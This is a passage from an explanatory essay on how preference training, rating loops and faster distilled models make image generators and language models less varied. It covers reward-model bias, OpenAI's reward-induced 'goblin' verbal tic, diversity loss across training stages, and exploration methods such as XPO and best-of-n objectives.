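HPSv3 also scored art poorly. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.9, which would have put them tenth out of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators. *The Scream* got 5.2, while attractive generated images often reach 10 to 15. In a test with 2,928 photographs that deliberately used blur, grain or extreme exposure, HPSv3 scored a clean generated picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt had asked for the effect and the clean picture left it out.

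How HPSv3's developers collected ratings may explain part of this. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. That rule would exclude an abstract or gloomy picture that half the raters love and half dislike, so the reward model is trained mostly on choices that hardly any raters dispute.

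Generators pick up the bias to different degrees. DanceFlux, a version of the open generator Flux trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, did especially badly. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. It also had trouble with negative emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its angry faces scored 0.27 for anger, down from 0.51 for the version of Flux it started from. Its happy faces scored 0.61, up from 0.50.

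Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore made its pictures more conventionally attractive without significantly reducing how often it followed the unusual prompts. Flux Krea's developers wanted to avoid the typical AI look and tuned the model to their own taste. It followed those prompts better than the other Flux models, but that may be partly because it started from a less processed version of Flux.

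DanceFlux often didn't produce a style even when the prompt named it. This weighs against the hope, which the theory leaves open, that users could still get any style by naming it even though a generator's default might narrow. Guo and colleagues worry that people will adapt to the generator instead, which they call "reversed alignment", but they did not study users.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that preference training made generated faces more attractive and less varied in attractiveness, and shifted them towards younger, female and lighter-skinned people. The paper relies on automatic classifiers for these traits and acknowledges that the classifiers encode the judgements of particular groups of annotators.

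It also found that the wording of the instructions to raters measurably changes how much of this bias enters the ratings. Midjourney asks which picture is more beautiful. If the finding carries over, asking which picture is more interesting, or which better fits the prompt, could lead to a different house style even with the same raters and images.

All of these experiments compare generators before and after preference training but don't repeat the rating process, so they don't show whether the bias grows over several versions.

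### Sameness from speed and from prompts

A generator's default look can also change when its developer only wants to make it faster. Many fast generators learn to imitate a slower one in fewer steps, which requires no ratings. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast generators with the slower models they replace. Each model made 64 pictures for every combination of 48 objects and four prompt wordings, and the prompts left details such as colour open. A vision-language model then labelled each object's colour.

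The distance between two sets of pictures is half the sum of the absolute differences in each colour's share. Suppose a slow generator makes 40% of its cars grey and 20% red, its fast replacement makes 20% grey and 40% red, and the other colours stay the same. The distance is 0.2, meaning a fifth of the cars have changed colour. After a correction for chance differences between samples, the measured distances ranged from 0.05 to 0.30.

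In the car example, the fast generator's cars are exactly as varied as the slow one's, but its typical car is different. Yin and colleagues found real cases like this, in which the spread of colours hardly changed but at least 30% of the pictures had moved to another colour before the correction. Across six pairs of generators, though, larger shifts usually came with larger changes in spread, which they take as a sign that the shifts overlap substantially with a loss of diversity.

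The direction of the colour shift depended on the method. Two of the fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL made fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while the fast version of Flux did the opposite. Speeding up generators therefore doesn't push them all towards one look, but it can still explain a sudden change on a single platform. A developer could easily miss that change, because changes in PickScore explained essentially none of the differences in colour shift between objects. Midjourney described V8 as about five times faster than its predecessor but hasn't explained how it achieved this, so outsiders can't tell how much of V8's new look came from ratings and how much from the faster process.

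When Yin and colleagues named a colour in the prompt, the difference between fast and slow generators shrank by 74% to 90%. The way people write prompts therefore also affects how alike a platform's pictures look. Short prompts leave more to the generator, but long ones can also make pictures look alike if everyone copies the same phrases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that persistent Midjourney users increasingly relied on popular phrases such as "highly detailed".

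Captions in the training data probably matter for the same reason. If captions for lighthouse pictures seldom mention the golden evening light, the generator may learn it as part of what "lighthouse" means. Raters could then see golden light in almost every pair from the first round, before anyone had expressed a preference for it.

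## Language models and the spread of verbal habits across releases

Midjourney's announcements describe what raters saw but reveal little about how their choices changed the model. The evidence on language models is better. OpenAI has traced one odd verbal habit to a training reward, and its account suggests that a rewarded habit can spread to prompts where it was not rewarded. Researchers can also test open models after each stage of training. These tests show that stories and poems become much less varied when a developer turns a language model into a chatbot, though part of that loss occurs before any training on preferences.

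### How goblins got into ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff then checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that did not look especially alarming at the time.

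Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time a clue to the cause was their concentration in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

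OpenAI then compared answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The words also appeared in many of the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with a surprising number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the references to frogs were legitimate.

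OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the playful answers happened to mention goblins, so the model began mentioning them more often. Some of its answers then became fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit.

### Which links OpenAI measured

OpenAI measured the rise in the words, their concentration in Nerdy responses, and the reward's bias. It also measured a parallel rise without the Nerdy instructions and the presence of the words in GPT-5.5's data. From this it inferred that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to everything else and that reused answers had carried it forward, though it said only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

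The inference is plausible, but the measurements don't rule out other causes. Instructions to be playful could produce extra goblins even with an unbiased reward, so the 66.7% figure alone doesn't show that the reward caused them. The parallel rise would also have occurred if some other reward had favoured whimsical language everywhere, although the audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out. A count of datasets also doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins in each one. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and then train a successor on each copy's answers.

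The case also differs from a rating loop in that the faulty signal was a training reward for a personality. OpenAI's account does not show that this signal came from user ratings or that users liked the goblins. The case is therefore evidence about what happens after raters or a badly designed score favour a habit. In the compounding model with a stable set of prompts, selection acts on each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding one kind of answer can change the others.

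### Why removing the personality was not enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's responses mentioned goblins less often. But a third of those mentions had come from responses without that personality. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy and still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it had started training before anyone found the cause. Deleting an option from a menu doesn't change what a model has already learned or the data its successor is training on. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning examples and how much from the reward itself, so it is uncertain whether reused answers alone would have kept goblins appearing in the model's output.

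As a stopgap, the company instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes users who noticed the habit in OpenClaw, a tool for running automated agents, where they found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins.

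*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. It describes a study by Juzek and Ward (2024) of 21 words that had become overused in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models pointed to preference training as a plausible contributor, but a small study with human raters did not settle the mechanism. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The same model name can also refer to different versions. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less.

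A verbal tic, like an image generator's house style, can spread without the outputs otherwise becoming more alike. For example, a chatbot could mention a goblin in a hundred explanations that have nothing else in common.

### Variety before and after preference training

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on preferences. The preference stage often uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When a developer publishes the model after each stage, researchers can see at which stage its answers lose variety.

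In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. Each version wrote 30 continuations for each of 100 poems, and the researchers measured the average distance between the continuations' embeddings. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after DPO.

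Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, finish short stories that had been cut off partway. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and each version wrote five endings from every cutoff point. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two smaller versions of Olmo 3, called Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks ranging from maths to fiction, with 16 answers per prompt.

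The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remains after each stage. The measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, Tulu 3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 46 | 24 |
| Style of story endings, OLMo 32B (Li and colleagues) | 83 | 37 to 43 |
| 15 tasks, Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38 | 34 |
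| 15 tasks, Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62 | 39 |

Variety fell at both stages in every row, but preference training accounted for anywhere from about 6% of the combined loss (for Think) to about 70% (for the story endings). The range in the story-endings row also covers a later stage of reinforcement learning. Results from other work are equally mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

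Karouzos and colleagues believe the training data explain much of the disagreement. The Think model was trained on answers written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a broader set of sources. Instruct's training started from the Think model after it had lost most of its variety, and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of what had been lost. So a loss of variety at one stage isn't necessarily permanent. Some of Instruct's preference pairs were also based on a GPT model's judgements rather than human ones.

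The model endings that Li and colleagues collected also became alike in a way that a reader might notice. Human endings to *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from endings to stories on StoryStar, a free self-publishing site, and to stories written in workshops. On one measure, the largest gap between human collections was 0.61, but the largest gap between the fully trained model's endings was 0.01, as it continued very different stories in almost the same voice.

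The emotions changed too. In the *New Yorker* endings, conflict appeared in about 47% of the base model's sentences, compared with 20% in the human originals and only about 7.5% in the fully trained model's endings. Emotionally neutral sentences rose to 45% in the fully trained model's endings, compared with 29% in the originals. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found these endings duller or identify which part of the training was responsible. The first step in their comparison is also less controlled than the second, because the base model received only the unfinished story, while the later versions were also instructed to continue it.

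### When less variety comes with better stories

A base model's stories can be varied because many of them are bad. On prompts for short fiction, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Vendi score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. Yet a language model judge chose the trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs, kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

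*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) takes quality into account when measuring variety and gets the opposite result from the studies in the table. Every kind of training after the base model increased what the paper calls effective semantic diversity, largely because quality improved. For example, suppose a base model writes 16 entirely different stories, of which three make sense, and a chatbot writes 16 sensible stories of five kinds. The base model's stories are more varied overall, but the chatbot produces five kinds of sensible story and the base model only three.

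Wording can also become more varied while the stories become more alike. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports that preference tuning increased the variety of wording in creative writing. In Karouzos and colleagues' fiction task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct words would have concluded that the fiction was becoming more varied.

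Training does not always make a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the texts they are supposed to imitate, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too much variety and too little. Because training on example answers has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, this again suggests that the effect depends on which examples a developer chooses.

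All of these studies compare stages in the making of a single model, which shows what one pass through preference training can do. A chatbot's next release might start from a new base model with its variety intact, so the studies don't show that chatbots become less varied from one release to the next.

### Raters who prefer the typical

The compounding model predicts that styles people like equally will keep their relative shares indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues argue that real ratings rarely leave such ties alone, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and they model it by splitting an answer's reward into two parts:

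reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

A base model learns from a huge amount of text, so when it assigns an answer a high probability, that is a rough sign that the answer is typical. If α is above zero, raters score answers higher for being typical.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness score, so any difference in helpfulness had to come from something else. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ± 0.07.

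The consequences follow from the formula for an ideal KL-penalised update. With τ as the weight of the penalty, adding typicality bias to the reward gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/τ) × e^(true usefulness/τ)

The exponent is above one, so common answers become more common even when rare ones are equally useful. Suppose a base model sets 60% of its stories in a lighthouse and 40% in a desert, and both kinds are equally good. If α and τ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the lighthouse's share rises to 69%.

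Zhang and colleagues analyse a single update, but their example can be extended to several. If the developer starts each round from the latest version and raters' sense of what is typical stays fixed, lighthouses reach about 84% after three rounds. If raters instead come to see the latest version's writing as typical, the exponent doubles each round and lighthouses reach 96%. Zhang and colleagues include the mere-exposure effect in what they mean by familiarity, so the second case is possible, but their data don't show whether it happens.

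The HelpSteer result is reasonable evidence that raters reward probable text, though it doesn't prove that familiarity is the reason. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing, so some of the apparent bias could be a preference for better answers. HelpSteer also contains requests to an assistant, where predictability may be a virtue, whereas people judging fiction might value surprise more. The estimates of α don't apply directly to the story example because they use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and HelpSteer's own rating scale.

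The Tulu 3 experiment doesn't isolate typicality bias, because about 70% of the loss of variety in the poems occurred while the model was trained on example answers, before it was trained on any preference pairs. Raters' bias could have contributed to that part of the loss only indirectly, for instance if the examples came from chatbots already trained on ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the variety was still available to users who asked for it. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. With this prompt, the Tulu 3 poems kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with under a quarter for ordinary requests. The gain may come from asking for several answers rather than from the probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary requests scored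 1.83, a request for a list scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. The loss therefore seems to affect what a chatbot writes by default more than what it can write.

Some developers use models to judge answers. If training makes these judges more conventional too, a model that writes more predictable stories might also favour predictability in its successors. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of models with 7 billion parameters. Training made the models' stories more predictable, but when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Their judgements did come to depend more on the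 stories' length and the order in which the two appeared. A loop with judges like these might favour longer stories, but there is little sign that the judges' preference for predictable writing would grow as their own writing became more predictable.

### Are different companies' models becoming alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend across 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The study used two sets of prompts. The first covered ten objects in the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The second, Infinity-Chat100, contains 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots.

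Each model answered every prompt once. The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the embedding distance between answers that different providers' models gave to the same prompt. For the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the chatbot requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

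Some providers released far more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. The trend was downward every time for both sets of prompts, so a few prolific companies probably didn't produce the result. However, the earliest groups contain few models, and later models might simply format their lists of uses in more similar ways. Patel and colleagues also want further checks on the wording of the prompts and the length of the answers.

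The study shows that answers from different companies' models became more alike. It can't show whether any one company's models became less varied, because it has only one answer per model and prompt. If two chatbots each suggest using a shoe as a plant pot half the time and as a doorstop the other half, their answers match in half of all comparisons. If both settle on the plant pot, their answers always match, and each chatbot gives a narrower range of answers. But two chatbots could also become more similar without narrowing. For example, one could switch from suggesting a hammer or a bookend to suggesting a plant pot or a doorstop, as the other already does. Collecting repeated answers to the same prompt from each model would distinguish these cases.

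### Shared data and borrowed answers

Companies can end up with similar models even without similar raters. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, using five nearly identical requests. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

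These words are rare in published fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Only the Allen Institute's model has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data. The words were also rare in the web text used to train the base model. Of the 78,958 stories in the later training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% among stories in the example answers, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

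Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably learned from preference data of this kind, which would explain why four companies' models write about the same lighthouse keeper. But the count covers only the accepted answer in each pair, and the rejected answers may have contained just as many lighthouses, so the higher share in the DPO data doesn't show that raters liked them.

Nobody has explained how under 4% of the training stories came to dominate the output. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that much of the rest is fan fiction or adult material, and that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content. Stories about Elias and his lighthouse may be what is left. Another possibility is that most of the training stories answer detailed requests, so they have less influence on what a model writes when someone just asks for a story.

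Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is the other main alternative explanation to ratings. If two companies fine-tune their models on answers from the same chatbot, both models could pick up its habits even if neither company used ratings. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distillation, shared data or common training methods from other causes of the trend. Leaving out pairs of models from the same provider doesn't solve this, because data and answers also pass between providers. For example, Olmo 3 Think's two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Olmo 3 Instruct learned partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

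Distillation is a better explanation than ratings for the large loss of variety in Think before preference training. It explains less well why variety fell again during DPO in all four comparisons, including on poems and short stories, where many different answers would have been equally good. The two causes can also work together. If a chatbot's style came partly from ratings, a new model trained on its answers can pick up the old raters' preferences even if none of their ratings are in its training data.

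## Whether exploration counteracts the narrowing

Exploration means deliberately showing raters outputs that the current generator would rarely produce, such as the woodcut lighthouse. A developer might do this to find outputs that people like better than anything the generator makes now, to learn people's tastes from fewer ratings, or to keep the finished generator varied. There are proofs and simulated tests for the first two aims. But success at either doesn't guarantee the third, because a generator trained with perfect knowledge of people's tastes may still make little except the kind they like best.

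Suppose woodcuts make up 0.1% of a generator's lighthouse images, and people would give them a reward 1 point higher than all the others, enough to win 73% of comparisons. If exploration works perfectly, the reward model learns this preference. With the KL penalty's weight τ at 0.1, the ideal update then raises woodcuts from 0.1% to 96% of the output, and the golden lighthouses almost disappear. With τ at 1, woodcuts rise only to 0.27%, so the output stays about as varied as before, but discovering woodcuts has barely improved it.

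### Giving unrated outputs the benefit of the doubt

In an ordinary rating round, raters see a random sample of the generator's outputs. Most theoretical proposals for improving on this rely on a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose lighthouse woodcuts have appeared in two pairs and won one. A reward model that scores woodcuts a point above other lighthouses fits those two answers just as well as one that scores them a point below. An optimistic developer uses the higher score, so the next version of the generator makes more woodcuts for raters to judge. If the woodcuts win, the developer has found something better, and if they lose, the new ratings correct the score.

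*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes the usual way to encourage exploration. The developer fits the reward model to the ratings but adds a bonus for reward models under which the best possible generator would score highly. This inflates the rewards of outputs whose true reward is uncertain and so draws the generator towards them.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, get a similar effect without a separate reward model. Their method, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round, the rater compares an output from the latest version with one from the original generator. Training then minimises

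DPO's loss on all ratings so far + α × Σ log(new probability of each rated output from the original generator)

where α sets the strength of exploration. The added term falls when the new version becomes less likely to produce what the original generator has already shown. Any probability taken from those outputs has to go to others. DPO's loss limits the change, because it rises if outputs that won their comparisons lose too much probability.

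For the ideal KL-penalised generator, τ × log(new probability / original probability) equals an output's reward minus a constant that measures the best score achievable for the prompt. Making the original generator's outputs less likely is therefore optimistic, because it amounts to assuming that this constant is larger, meaning that something better exists elsewhere.

The term falls when outputs differ from the original generator's, even if they don't differ from each other. For example, a version that produced only neon lighthouses instead of golden ones would reduce the term.

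### What XPO's guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the ideal KL-penalised score after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to C/ε². The coverability coefficient, C, is small if one fixed mix of outputs could cover everything any candidate generator might favour. If there were only ten possible lighthouses, C would be at most 10, because an even mix would cover them all. If each candidate generator could concentrate on a different picture out of millions, C would be enormous.

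The proof also assumes that ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the model being trained can represent the ideal generator, and that every output's probability stays within a fixed factor of its original value. The last assumption limits what exploration can find. Xie and colleagues say that XPO can explore outside the initial model's support, which means it can reach outputs to which that model gives zero probability. But zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the guarantee can cover a woodcut that appears once in 100,000 attempts but not one the generator can't make.

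Training must also find the minimum of the new objective, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as τ approaches zero, where exploration matters most. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This is a known difficulty with the Bradley-Terry model, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* attempts to remove it.

A KL penalty can interfere with an exploration bonus. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that earlier bonuses, which Xie and colleagues describe as similar to theirs, can fail to steer a KL-penalised generator towards underexplored outputs.

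Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter language model over three rounds, using a preference model instead of human raters. On the chatbot benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, XPO scored 29.4 and 27.2, while ordinary DPO with the same amount of data scored 27.3 and 24.9. The researchers warn that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so gains of about 2 points are only weak evidence that XPO performs better. The main results measure the quality of answers but not their variety.

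A simpler form of exploration was competitive. For one model in the comparison, developers had generated eight answers to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. It scored 31.7 and 23.1, better than XPO on one benchmark and worse on the other, but needed four times as many generated answers.

### When ordinary sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their greedy sampling uses the latest estimate of people's preferences without adding a bonus for uncertainty, though the generator's outputs are still random. They prove that regret, the total shortfall from the ideal KL-penalised generator, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimistic methods, which do add the bonus, have the same rate.

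The results are compatible because their constants depend on τ. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the ideal update can't multiply or divide any output's probability by more than e^(1/τ). When τ is 1, this factor is 2.7, so a style that was reasonably common at the start stays reasonably common, and raters keep seeing it under ordinary sampling. When τ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The guarantee for greedy sampling still holds, but the bound on regret is multiplied by that factor.

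Xie and colleagues show that the problem at small τ is real. They construct an example with only two possible outputs, in which the original generator rarely produces the better one. For τ below about 0.087, ordinary online DPO has a substantial chance of falling well short of the ideal for at least ½ × e^(1/(8τ)) comparisons, because raters may never see the better output. That minimum is about 6 comparisons when τ is 0.05 and about 134,000 when τ is 0.01. The example is a worst case and doesn't show that such gaps are common.

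Both algorithms also draw one output in each pair from the original generator, a safeguard that many services lack. Raters therefore keep seeing the original mix of styles, however much the latest version has changed. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both outputs from the latest version can prevent adequate exploration at small τ, even if the original generator covers the good outputs well. A service that shows two pictures from its newest version therefore can't rely on either guarantee, but it could easily add an older version's picture to every pair.

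The theory also measures the penalty from the original generator in every round. If a developer measures it from the latest version instead, the effective penalty weakens with each update, so greedy sampling might be adequate in the first few rounds but not later, even with the same settings.

In Wu and colleagues' simulation, greedy and optimistic sampling converged at similar rates, and greedy sampling accumulated slightly more regret. With six possible actions and τ set to 1, no action could become very rare unless it was rare at the start, so the simulation doesn't test the case in which woodcuts disappear from view.

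*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger result using a less demanding test. The test checks only whether the output that the reward model ranks first is truly the best, and ignores the generator's overall mix of outputs. Under suitable assumptions, greedy sampling's total loss on this test stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. The reward model can finish learning which output is best while the generator's probabilities are still some way from their target.

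Kang assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every other by a minimum margin. That is plausible for a request with one clearly best answer, but thousands of different pictures might suit "a lighthouse at dusk" almost equally well. Picking one that isn't the best would reduce the reward only slightly. But a test that checks only the top choice doesn't measure whether the generator still produces the other good pictures.

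### Choosing which pairs to show

Exploration can also mean choosing comparisons that reveal more about people's tastes. gwern complained that Midjourney's random pairs were very inefficient for this. If a model already predicts that he will choose one picture 95% of the time, his answer carries little information. The standard measure, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the first picture wins. A 50:50 comparison carries 1 bit and a 95:5 comparison about 0.29 bits, so the first is worth more than three of the second. Gwern guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons could have taught the system more about his taste than 1,500 of the ones he got.

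The bit count measures how unpredictable the answer is, which is only an upper limit on what a developer can learn from it. Raters also split 50:50 between two copies of the same picture, and the developer learns nothing from their choices. The answer to a useful pair is uncertain because the developer doesn't yet know the person's taste.

To learn how much someone values warm light, a developer can ask them to choose between two pictures that differ in warmth by *d*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information this choice gives about the person's weight on warmth is proportional to p(1 − p) × d², where *p* is the probability that they choose the warmer picture. If each unit of warmth adds 1 to the reward, pictures 0.3 units apart give a 57:43 comparison, and the answer carries almost a full bit. Pictures 2.4 units apart give a 92:8 comparison, and the answer carries only 0.41 bits but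 about 20 times as much information about the weight. At larger differences, the answers become too predictable and the information about the weight falls.

This helps explain a disagreement about what raters should see. Gwern wanted pairs that were as similar as possible except in their aesthetics. When he chose between a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting, nobody could tell whether he was reacting to the subject, the medium or some flaw. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) instead chooses sets of pictures whose features lie far apart. Its method can separate the effects of several features by combining many choices, if its embedding captures those features. It can't correct for a deformed hand that the embedding doesn't register, so Gwern's advice still makes sense for such faults.

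Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that make estimates as precise as possible. Schacht and colleagues apply it to the prompts that generate the pictures. Because the user's taste is unknown at the start, the method assumes that each picture shown is equally likely to be preferred. It then searches for prompts that would reveal the most about the user's preferences across the embedding.

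Schacht and colleagues tested the method with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using GPT-4.1-mini as a simulated user. The language model received a target style, such as noir or watercolour, and repeatedly chose the best match from four pictures. The researchers then checked how often the learned taste predicted 60 further choices, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With designed queries, accuracy stayed at around 60% whether the method had learned from 60 choices or 300, but with random queries, accuracy dropped when the method had fewer choices to learn from.

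So careful selection can reduce the number of ratings needed, at least when the user is a program with a stated and consistent taste. The flat line also shows that the extra 240 choices added little, as gwern found with his own later ratings. At 60% accuracy, the method still fails to predict many choices, perhaps because it assumes that taste is a simple weighted sum of features.

The method shows users varied pictures to learn each person's taste. In a version of the experiment with four prompt-writing models, training separated their prompts into four distinct clusters. The personalised generator then moves towards the user's taste. For a user who likes sunshine, for example, a plain photograph of a gate became a sunnier one. This may be just what that user wants, but it narrows the range of pictures each user gets.

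Ratings of selected pairs can also mislead developers who later reuse them. If a service often shows woodcuts because its predictions about them are uncertain, the frequency of woodcuts in its records doesn't reflect how often users ask for them. Schacht and colleagues warn that methods like theirs may create long-term biases in datasets. Developers who reuse the ratings need to know how the service chose the pairs.

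### Changing what training rewards

If better information doesn't preserve variety, a developer can change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes collapse and that the KL penalty only resists it. Its proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by the generator's current probability of producing that output. A rare output therefore gets a larger scaled reward each time it appears, to offset how seldom it appears.

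For this to work, training has to treat that probability as a fixed number during each update, since otherwise it would cancel out of the average. The generator then settles into producing each kind of output in proportion to its reward. These target shares don't depend on the previous version's shares, so a small advantage doesn't compound over repeated updates. If a developer adds a KL penalty, the result lies between these target shares and the original generator's.

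Rewards that come from comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer has to choose one, and the choice affects proportional shares. In the earlier lighthouse example, glossy, painterly and sketched pictures had rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which would give them shares of 71%, 29% and 0%. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, but the shares become 41%, 32% and 27%.

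The choice of zero therefore sets the balance between variety and quality. On the original scale, the average reward would be 0.41 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, compared with 0.5 if every picture were glossy. The second average is almost the same as before training, so the generator would keep its variety but barely improve. A developer would also have to decide which pictures count as the same kind, because the probability of any exact picture is too small to be useful.

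Gwern prefers to train a generator for the best picture in a batch instead of the average. This differs from the curation services already do when users pick one picture out of four. Curation trains the generator to make every picture more like the winner, whereas a best-of-n objective gives it credit for the whole set if at least one picture is excellent.

Suppose 60% of users want glossy lighthouses, 40% want painterly ones, and the generator can't tell who is asking. To please the most people with a single picture, it should make only glossy ones, which satisfies 60% of users. If each user gets two pictures and needs to like only one, the best mix is 60% glossy and 40% painterly, which satisfies 76%. With four pictures, the best mix is about 53% glossy and 47% painterly, which satisfies 94%.

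The benefit of a mixed set depends on users having different preferences. If everyone preferred glossy pictures and the generator could make them reliably, an all-glossy set would be best under either objective. A developer who used a single reward model for all users would create the same situation, because the model's scores don't show where users disagree. Personalisation also reduces the need for a mixed set, because the generator can use what is known about a user's preferences instead of covering several possibilities.

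A best-of-n objective can favour an adventurous generator even when everyone agrees on which pictures are better, if the generator's occasional successes are much better than a safe picture. Gwern argued for this objective without testing it, and acknowledged that it is harder to train for. A user who sees only two or four pictures would be less tolerant of failures.

### Adding variety when the picture is made

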